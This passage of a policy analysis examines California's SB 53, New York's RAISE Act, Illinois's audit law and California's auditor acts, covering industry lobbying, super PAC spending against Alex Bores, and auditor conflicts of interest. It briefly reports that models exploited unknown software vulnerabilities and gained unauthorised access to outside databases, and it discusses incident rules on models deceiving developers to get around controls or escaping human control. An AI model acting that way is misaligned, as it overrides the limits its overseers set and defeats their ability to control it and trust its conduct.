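Legislators also narrowed the requirement to report stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The July text covered any theft, but the enacted law counts a theft as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer that loses a frontier model to a foreign government therefore need not report it if nobody is hurt. Legislators removed the July text's whistleblower protection for contractors. They also let developers send the state a confidential summary of their risk assessments of internal models, instead of publishing the assessments as the July text required.

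Some changes went against the industry. The July amendments halved the casualty threshold in the definition, from 100 people to 50. The enacted law places basic duties on frontier developers with low revenue, whom the July text left out, and drops a 30-day grace period for minor first violations. The $10 million maximum penalty that was removed had applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger for a second time. The first such offence carried a maximum of $1 million, as it does now. For a harmless mistake, the maximum rose from $10,000 to $1 million, although the amount must depend on the severity of the violation.

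### Who asked for the changes

The committee's staff wrote in September that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", and listed the cuts under that heading. This is unusually direct evidence of why the bill was narrowed, since the staff worked for the committee that had added the audits. The list does not show which opponent asked for which cut. The best record of that is a July letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations listed what they wanted.

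Some of the coalition's requests closely match the final text. The coalition objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers, and the enacted law gives the office no such power. The coalition also complained that the bill's definitions of "dangerous capability" and "catastrophic risk" overlapped, and legislators merged them. It asked legislators to exclude public information and cases where the model made no material contribution, to require less detail about safety methods, and to let existing model cards serve as transparency reports, and the final text included all of these changes.

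Other changes do not match the coalition's requests. The coalition opposed any threshold based on company size, so it is unlikely to have proposed the higher revenue threshold. The earlier figure of $100 million had appeared that month in a proposal by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but neither committee analysis records who wanted to raise it to $500 million. The coalition objected to the bill's description of contractors as employees and suggested another term that would have covered both, but legislators removed contractors entirely. The coalition also asked for 60 days to correct any violation and did not get them. Its July letter does not mention audits because the draft it addressed did not yet include them.

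Much of the bargaining over SB 53 happened in private. Twice a year the Assembly Appropriations Committee decides in secret which bills go forward. The San Francisco Public Press reports that SB 53 left that committee on 29 August in a weaker form, and that dozens more changes followed by 5 September, after talks that involved the governor's office, technology companies and advocacy groups. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an article in the San Francisco Public Press, reports that in November Wiener himself could not recall key details of the late changes to the whistleblower rules. The article also lists the right to redact trade secrets as one way the final law was weaker, but the July text already contained that right.

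On this evidence, SB 53 is a case of weak capture, achieved by weakening the bill. The bill's declared purpose was to give the public reliable information about frontier models, and the committee thought this required outside checks. Legislators moved the text away from that purpose, most clearly by removing the audits and the duty to report stolen weights. Trade associations lobbied for a narrower bill, and the committee's staff attributed the narrowing to the opposition. The request to remove the power that the Attorney General lost is documented. The removal of the audits is probably linked to the industry, but no published document shows a particular company asking for it.

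Some of the requests also served the public. A developer that published the details of its cybersecurity would help attackers, and the expert report had urged caution about this. The report also advised legislators to focus on dangers beyond those of older tools such as search engines, which supports excluding public information.

The companies benefited from the other cuts, though Wiener's supporters can defend them as necessary to pass any law, which explains why he accepted them after just losing a stronger bill. There is a better argument for dropping the audits, because few qualified auditors existed, as commenters on a draft of the expert report had pointed out. But the July text had already allowed more than four years for that to change.

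### Whether the law protects large companies

Suppose that complying with all of SB 53's duties costs any developer $2 million a year, the same fixed cost as in the earlier example. That is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, 0.4% for one that earns $500 million, and 0.004% for one that earns $50 billion. If the full duties applied to every developer, the smallest of these companies would pay 5,000 times the share of revenue that the largest pays, and might well give up.

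The revenue threshold removes most of that difference. The $10 million company has only the basic duties, a page of facts about each model and a report if something goes badly wrong. Companies just above the threshold then pay the largest share of their revenue, 0.4%. That is still a hundred times the $50 billion company's share, but too little to keep a competitor out of the market.

Few small companies are subject to even the basic duties. According to a finding in the July draft, developing models at this scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a start-up that builds its product on another company's model does not normally count as a frontier developer.

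The cost of complying is probably modest for large companies too. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and other frontier developers already did. Anthropic supported the bill, so it had reason to play down the burden, but the main developers had published safety frameworks before the law required them.

Anthropic may gain something from SB 53. Its letter warned that developers could otherwise feel pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and the law makes it harder for a rival to save money that way. But those rivals are other large companies, so this is not evidence that incumbents used the law to keep out newcomers. The trade associations' proposal would have been worse for newcomers. They wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk, regardless of who made it, which could have brought small developers under the full duties.

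The penalties favour the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, but 0.002% for one earning $50 billion. The fine is half the hypothetical cost of a year's compliance, so a very large developer that cared only about money might prefer a single fine to complying. However, repeated violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit would hurt its reputation.

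### Compute, capability or company

Every critical-risk law must define which developers it covers. A compute threshold lets a company estimate before training starts whether it will be covered. But compute is an imperfect guide to danger, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations as training methods improve. California's experts concluded that a compute threshold, if legislators use one at all, works best as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. They pointed to the European Union, which uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations but lets its regulator consider other criteria, such as a model's test results or number of users.

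Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed SB 53, argued that the law should select models by their capabilities and how people use them. These criteria are closer to the real concern, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it, and the developer usually runs the first tests. A company could affect whether the law applied to it by testing less thoroughly. The experts therefore suggested judging any threshold partly by how early a company can tell whether it is covered and whether outsiders can verify this.

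The experts were also wary of thresholds that depend on the company. They warned that these could miss a small organisation that builds an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had, and that a revenue test could catch huge firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids catching those firms, because a bank or a supermarket chain must also pass the compute threshold. It only partly solves the problem of small developers. A small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has the basic duties, but the law imposes none for a dangerous model trained with less.

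Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, defended company-based rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would select developers by a feature of the business, such as its spending on AI research and development, and then regulate how the whole company manages risk. They argue that many dangers come from a company's general conduct, such as its security or its internal use of unreleased models, and that a rule tied to a single training run will become outdated. A spending test would also close a gap in SB 53, whose full duties don't apply to a laboratory with low revenue. Such a laboratory may have nothing to sell yet but can still train a frontier model with billions of dollars from investors.

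By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider how simple and verifiable each definition is, and consult academics, industry and open-source developers. But the department can only advise. Changing a definition requires a new statute, and the groups that narrowed SB 53 in 2025 can lobby on that statute too.

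### The first year

The law took effect in January 2026. That November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) described in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, how hypothetical risks had become real in the year after the law passed. Models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They wrote that California still had basic choices to make about which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also wanted the state to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents.

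The law's definition of a critical safety incident is one obstacle to that. Suppose a model breaks into another company's database during a test, and nobody is hurt. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it is very large. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. Developers therefore don't have to report many of the warning signs that would help the state prepare.

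Enforcement depends heavily on insiders. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), California's Department of Justice had asked for eight staff, at about $2 million a year, and warned that it could not do the work without new money. That estimate predates the decision to give incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

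The summary of the Carnegie report mentions no lawsuit or penalty under the law, but this is only weak evidence that there had been none. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must each publish a yearly account of the reports they have reviewed. Both accounts will omit the companies' names, and the public cannot request the underlying reports.

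## New York: the RAISE Act and the campaign against its sponsor

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which was stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with California's wording, and the rewritten law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Meanwhile, Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, ran for Congress, and political committees with backers in the technology industry spent about $29 million for and against him.

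Companies and their investors could therefore influence AI policy either by negotiating over the text of a law or by spending money to elect or defeat lawmakers.

### From the June text to the 2026 amendment

The state Senate passed the bill on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, as Andrews reported for the IAPP. The bill was closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the bill's threshold for such harm as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

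Hochul signed the June text after agreeing with the legislature on what would replace it. In her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, she announced the deal and complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity." New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in the next session. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), legislators took much of the new text from California, including the rule on which models the law covers, but kept several important provisions of their own.

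The final amendment, S. 8828, repeals the June article and puts a new one in its place.

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Basic duties above 10^26 operations; full duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Same as New York's amended law |
| Harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | Same as New York's amended law |
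| Limits on release | No release of models that pose unreasonable risk | No safety limit, but large developers must file a disclosure statement | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million per violation |
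| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

The most important provision lost was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Its supporters and critics disagreed about who would have applied it. MultiState described it as covering models that the developer itself judged too dangerous. *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, objected that the Attorney General would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. Both could be right, since the developer would have judged the risk before release and the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement in court.

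The amended law instead uses California's requirement that a large frontier developer publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of danger, it must keep that promise, but only until it rewrites the framework.

### What New York has that California lacks

A developer in New York has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. According to the bill text published by the New York State Senate, the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so most early warning signs still don't have to be reported.

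The new office can also make rules. California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature to update its law, but New York's office can consider requiring further reports and publications, such as more information after an incident, without a new statute. This makes the law easier to strengthen later, but it also opens the rules to lobbying. A few companies will have most of the technical knowledge, and the press will probably pay less attention to the rulemaking than it paid to the bill.

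Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Unlike the certificate requirements that kept newcomers out of trucking, the rule doesn't require a company to prove that the public needs its service, and it gives rivals no right to object. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

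The same companies must pay for the office. The law divides the cost into "pro rata shares" but does not say whether those shares depend on revenue. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and ten developers pay equally. Each pays $500,000, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.001% for one earning $50 billion. Equal shares would favour the largest companies, but the amount is too small to drive anyone out of the market. The fees also reduce the risk that the law goes unenforced for lack of money, a problem California's Department of Justice had warned about.

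New York's lack of whistleblower protection makes enforcement harder, because an office that relies on companies' reports will have trouble discovering what they leave out.

### Dilution or alignment

Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Bores, announced its signing in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) and claimed that technology companies had spent "millions" lobbying against it. Before the vote, some opponents had publicly criticized the bill in a joint letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, which called its burdens "unworkable" and warned that it would obstruct innovation.

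The amendment can be read as a victory for those opponents. It removed the bar on release and the discretion that the Reason Foundation objected to. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalties fell by 90%. The June text would have applied from March 2026, 90 days after signing, so the companies also gained more than nine months. The change in scope helps some of them too. As in California, a well-funded laboratory that earns little now has only the basic duties and faces no fine for breaking them, whereas the June text gave it the full duties.

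Hochul's defenders can answer that the same few companies must comply with both states' laws. If New York and California define a frontier model differently, a developer has to produce two sets of documents about the same risks, and the public learns little from the second. Aligning New York's law with California's also made parts of it stricter. The changes halved the number of casualties needed for an event to count as a catastrophe, added a model's escape from human control to the list of dangers, and extended some duties to developers whose training costs less than $100 million.

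This defence is convincing for the definitions and the published documents but not for the penalties. A company that obeys the law pays no fine in either state, so a higher maximum in New York would not have added to its paperwork. Uniformity does not require a $1 million limit either, since New York kept a higher one for repeat violations. Still, the cut matters less than it seems, because neither maximum would trouble a very large company much. For one with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum for a first violation fell from 0.02% of revenue to 0.002%.

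Copying another state's law can also carry over concessions that companies won there. For example, New York's amendment requires developers to report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. California's legislators added that limit while SB 53 faced industry opposition. Once one state has weakened a rule, companies can ask other states to match it for consistency, which sounds more reasonable than asking for a weaker rule.

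The evidence of capture is weaker here than in California, where a trade-association letter listed specific requests and legislative staff attributed the cuts to the opposition. In New York, it remains unclear which company, if any, asked for each change. The text did move away from the June bill's purpose of keeping unreasonably dangerous models off the market, which benefits the companies that bill would have bound. Hochul may have accepted the industry's arguments or reached the same view on her own. Weak capture through weakening the bill is plausible, but the public evidence does not establish it.

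### The money for and against Bores

In August 2025, two months after the bill passed, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. The network prefers a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database of political spending by technology companies.

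Nearly all the money in its main committee came from two investors and one couple. The committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Such a small group hardly faces Olson's free-rider problem, because each donor knows the project would shrink noticeably without them.

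The main group on the other side was Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards and has its own network of super PACs. By the end of June it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic says it has given the group $40 million, which would be about half of that sum. It also says the group may use its donations only for public education and policy work, not to influence any candidate's election.

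Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 through Think Big, its committee for Democratic primaries. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores by February, and Public First Action's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, responded with an initial $450,000 to support him. The main committees eventually spent the following amounts:

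| Committee | Position on Bores | Spending | Known backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against | $8.2 million | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $15.0 million | Public First Action and its network |
| You Can Push Back | For | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | For | $2.5 million | AI workers and people in the AI safety and effective altruism movements |

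The first two figures are totals from federal filings, compiled by December 2026 in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) and on its page for Jobs and Democracy PAC. The other two come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, published just after the vote. That article and Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) both put the total at over $27 million. The later filings raise it to about $29 million, close to the figure WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported at the time.

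Most of the support for Bores came late. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, gives a running total of $3.9 million. The committee therefore spent about $11 million, nearly three-quarters of its final total, in the last two weeks. Think Big had spent $6.5 million by then, according to its own *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

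Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, and for taking donations from its employees. The advertisements also criticised the support he received from rival political committees. An industry group was attacking the sponsor of an AI safety law for his ties to the technology industry, which makes sense if few people vote on AI policy. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues.

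Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, won the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). With most votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had shown interest in the seat. Rogelberg reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

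### Campaign money as a route to capture

It is hard to tell whether the advertisements changed the result. Lasher was already the favourite. He had worked for Hochul, and both she and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, gave at least $10 million to support him, more than Think Big spent against Bores. Bores's odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks had brought him national press coverage and helped him attract donors. But the $11 million his supporters spent at the end produced no visible gain, since polls in May had already shown him either ahead of Lasher or within four points of him.

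The spending may have been meant to influence other politicians more than to win this seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. He said Leading the Future wanted them to learn that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's input becomes a target, while Public First Action wanted to show that it would support them. Transformer compares the attack on Bores to the 2024 campaign in which the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The network's spending fits this explanation. By late November 2026, Citation Needed had counted $37.3 million across 50 races, and Bores was the only candidate the network had paid to oppose.

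A threat of this kind can be much cheaper than lobbying against every bill. Suppose 100 state legislators are considering AI safety bills, and each fears an $8 million campaign against them. Carrying out every threat would cost $800 million, but a single $8 million campaign could make many of the legislators more cautious. The public would never see most of the effect, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record.

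The threat is less credible if another group will spend more to defend the target. Bores' supporters outspent Think Big by about two and a half to one, although Olson's theory suggests that the many people who would benefit from a safety law should struggle to organise. But these donors were unrepresentative of the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to another super PAC in the Public First network, and several of his employees also gave large sums. That super PAC passed $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC eleven days before the primary, according to Transformer.

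Rogelberg's description of the race as a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI is too simple. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that OpenAI says it is not involved in the elections, and that Brockman gives in a "personal capacity". By early June, Bores had received 21 donations from OpenAI employees, totaling $57,500, as well as donations from employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to Transformer. The personal donations show that people within the industry, and even within one company, disagreed about regulation, but they do not show what the companies themselves wanted.

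Critics could still suspect Anthropic's leaders of supporting regulation to keep rivals out. The RAISE Act is poorly suited to that purpose, because its full duties apply to Anthropic and spare small companies. But the suspicion is hard to test when donors can remain anonymous. About three-quarters of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money came directly from Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors, and Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to either. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that seeks stricter enforcement of campaign finance law, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission that made unproven allegations about spending reports by Think Big and its Republican counterpart.

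The campaign against Bores does not meet the test for capture. Leading the Future's donors acted openly and meant to influence AI policy, but no law or regulation is known to have changed as a result. The primary was for a seat in Congress and came six months after Hochul's deal, so its outcome could not have changed the deal's terms. To show that the spending deterred other legislators, researchers would need to compare the bills those legislators sponsored before and after the race, and check whether those most exposed to a costly primary became more cautious than the rest.

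## Illinois and California: required audits and who checks the auditors

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most of it follows the laws of California and New York, but it also requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. No earlier American law contains this duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California's legislators had dropped a similar duty from SB 53.

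Outside audits address the complaint that developers assess their own work, but an auditor that depends on a company for its income may hesitate to criticise it. In September 2026, California passed two laws about who may audit AI systems, although neither requires an audit.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines the same way as California and New York. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets that definition, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duty to have a safety framework begins on the same day, a year after the whistleblower rules. The first auditors will therefore examine frameworks that are new in Illinois, though most of these companies already publish one for California.

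The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has complied with section 10, which largely matches California's duties on safety frameworks, model reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe, so a developer that sets itself a lax limit and stays within it passes.

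The Illinois statute limits the audit to section 10, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations in general. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor need not check whether the developer hid an incident from the state. The auditor might still find out, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

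The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect the developer's security but make it harder to check the auditor's conclusions later. The Act doesn't expressly give the auditor access to the models themselves or to employees.

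The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", where it fell short and how it could improve. The report must name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact, but may do so only where necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to obey another law, and must explain its reasons as far as it safely can. Those officials can also request the report, but the same redactions apply, so the Act gives nobody in government a clear right to read all of it.

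To protect the auditor's independence, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must also be competent, including having experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. The Act contains no penalty for an auditor that signs a careless or false report.

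### Support from both parties and two developers

SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its sponsors included the Democratic Speaker of the House and the Republican leaders of both chambers. The votes may have been nearly unanimous partly because the bill moved quickly. The Senate adopted the last amendments on 21 May and voted the same day, and the House approved that text six days later.

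OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of one of the Californian bills. In 2025, by contrast, Californian trade associations opposed SB 53, and its audit clause disappeared. But trade associations represent many companies that never train a frontier model, and OpenAI and Anthropic had less to fear because both already publish frameworks and can easily afford an audit.

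An audit can also help an honest developer by exposing a rival that breaks its own promises. Small companies don't have to be audited, so the support for the requirement is weak evidence that incumbents are using it to keep out smaller competitors. The support is also weak evidence that the audits will be strict, because each developer will choose its own auditor.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states' similar laws are in practice a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. If so, the Illinois reports will be useful outside Illinois too: if one showed that a developer had ignored its own framework, California's Attorney General could investigate under SB 53. Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule requires outside audits that are at least as strict.

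### Regulators that compete for customers

The Californian acts draw on "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of a given type of accident, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcomes. Officials then have to measure results but don't have to write technical rules that may soon become obsolete.

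*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary version. Government would authorise several private bodies, each with its own standards and its own ways of checking that developers meet them. A developer that opted in and met a body's standards would be protected from tort lawsuits, in which injured people sue for damages, over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. This protection could be worth a great deal to a developer.

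Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that his proposal has safeguards against a "race to the bottom". That danger is serious, because developers want the protection and have a strong incentive to pick the body that grants it most easily. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government can at least compare outcomes and punish a lax regulator, but this check barely works for critical risks. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, a regulator that raises it to 2% will still usually go decades without a disaster, and will look as good as its competitors.

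### California's two acts

Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored SB 813. The final version is far more modest than his proposal. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and describe their methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, such as for a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report.

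The act expressly does not require any company to hire such an organisation, and it does not give companies the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposed. In a case about harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the company underwent an audit, but this does not settle the case. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence.

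AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors, covering anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029 these auditors must register with the state, and the public can report their misconduct. They may not audit their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Their reports must disclose any important gaps in their access, which Illinois does not expressly require. However, the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

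An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators weakened this protection, and the final act bars them only during the audit. An auditor can therefore write a favorable report and start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

Licensed accountants must register, but if they follow their profession's existing standards, the act treats them as having met its rules on independence and specialised expertise. This exemption seems to extend to any extra standards the agency adopts later. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the rules, the state board that licenses accountants investigates. There is a reasonable case for treating accountants differently, because they already have enforceable standards and few AI auditors do. But it also gives an established profession an advantage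 over specialist firms in a new market, and accounting standards were not written to cover cyberattacks or bioweapons.

The July version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of safety standards, one for legal compliance and one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the necessary expertise. The trade association TechNet objected that a separate two-tier system in California would add to a patchwork of state rules. The final act has neither the commission nor the tiers. This resembles capture by weakening, but the match between the objections and the result does not show who persuaded the legislators. Some of the criticism was fair, and the committee's staff suggested giving the commission more help.

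The associations' positions are harder to defend when taken together. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent", without proper standards or enough resources. The Assembly committee suggested that this was why audit clauses had repeatedly failed in California, including in bills on companion chatbots and health care. Yet TechNet opposed SB 813, which proposed to write standards, and the Chamber opposed it unless amended. Audits will never begin if companies can resist them for lack of standards and also resist standards because they might lead to a new layer of rules.

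### Why an auditor might be lenient

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and could keep the work for another five years. It discovers a serious breach and believes that reporting it would lose the client, and with it $1 million in profit. If a lenient report has a 10% chance of being exposed, the auditor does better by being lenient unless exposure would cost it more than $10 million, which a small firm may not have.

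Competition among auditors makes this worse. Developers can ask several auditors how they would interpret a vague promise, and hire the one with the most convenient answer. Even if every auditor is honest, those with relaxed views get more work than strict ones, until the relaxed views become normal practice.

Perhaps a dozen companies will need frontier audits, so losing one client could also cost an auditor much of its income. Many people who understand frontier models have worked at the developers or may want to, and the pay there is high. Government officials, who usually know less than the auditor, will have trouble recognising a lenient report.

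Two rule changes would alter the auditor's incentives in the example. If random checks raised the chance of exposure to 50%, an auditor with more than $2 million to lose from exposure would report the breach. If someone other than the developer chose the auditor, and the developer could not dismiss it, the auditor would lose nothing by reporting the breach. Researchers have tested both changes together on factories in India.

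### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have yearly environmental audits, and the plants normally choose and pay their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a change to this arrangement for two years among 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development policy, reports that 233 plants entered the new system while the rest continued as before. The researchers chose which plants entered at random, so they could attribute later differences between the groups to the reform.

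In the new system, each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread among plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

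This is the best evidence that an auditor's incentives affect both the audit report and the company's behaviour. It does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI safety. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the numbers, whereas two experts may disagree in good faith about whether a developer's tests were adequate. But some promises in a safety framework are almost as easy to check, such as a promise to finish a given test before releasing the model.

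### Credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks combined thousands of home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate their safety. A bank could seek preliminary opinions from several agencies and hire the most generous. It needed a high rating because regulations limited many investors' purchases of securities without one. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

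The agencies also made honest mistakes, since their models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. So the downgrades alone don't prove that fees corrupted the ratings. A study of corporate bonds by the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn is more direct evidence about competition. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. This weakens the case that competition among private bodies will raise standards, at least where the company being assessed is the customer.

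In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate such securities, instead of letting banks choose the agencies. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

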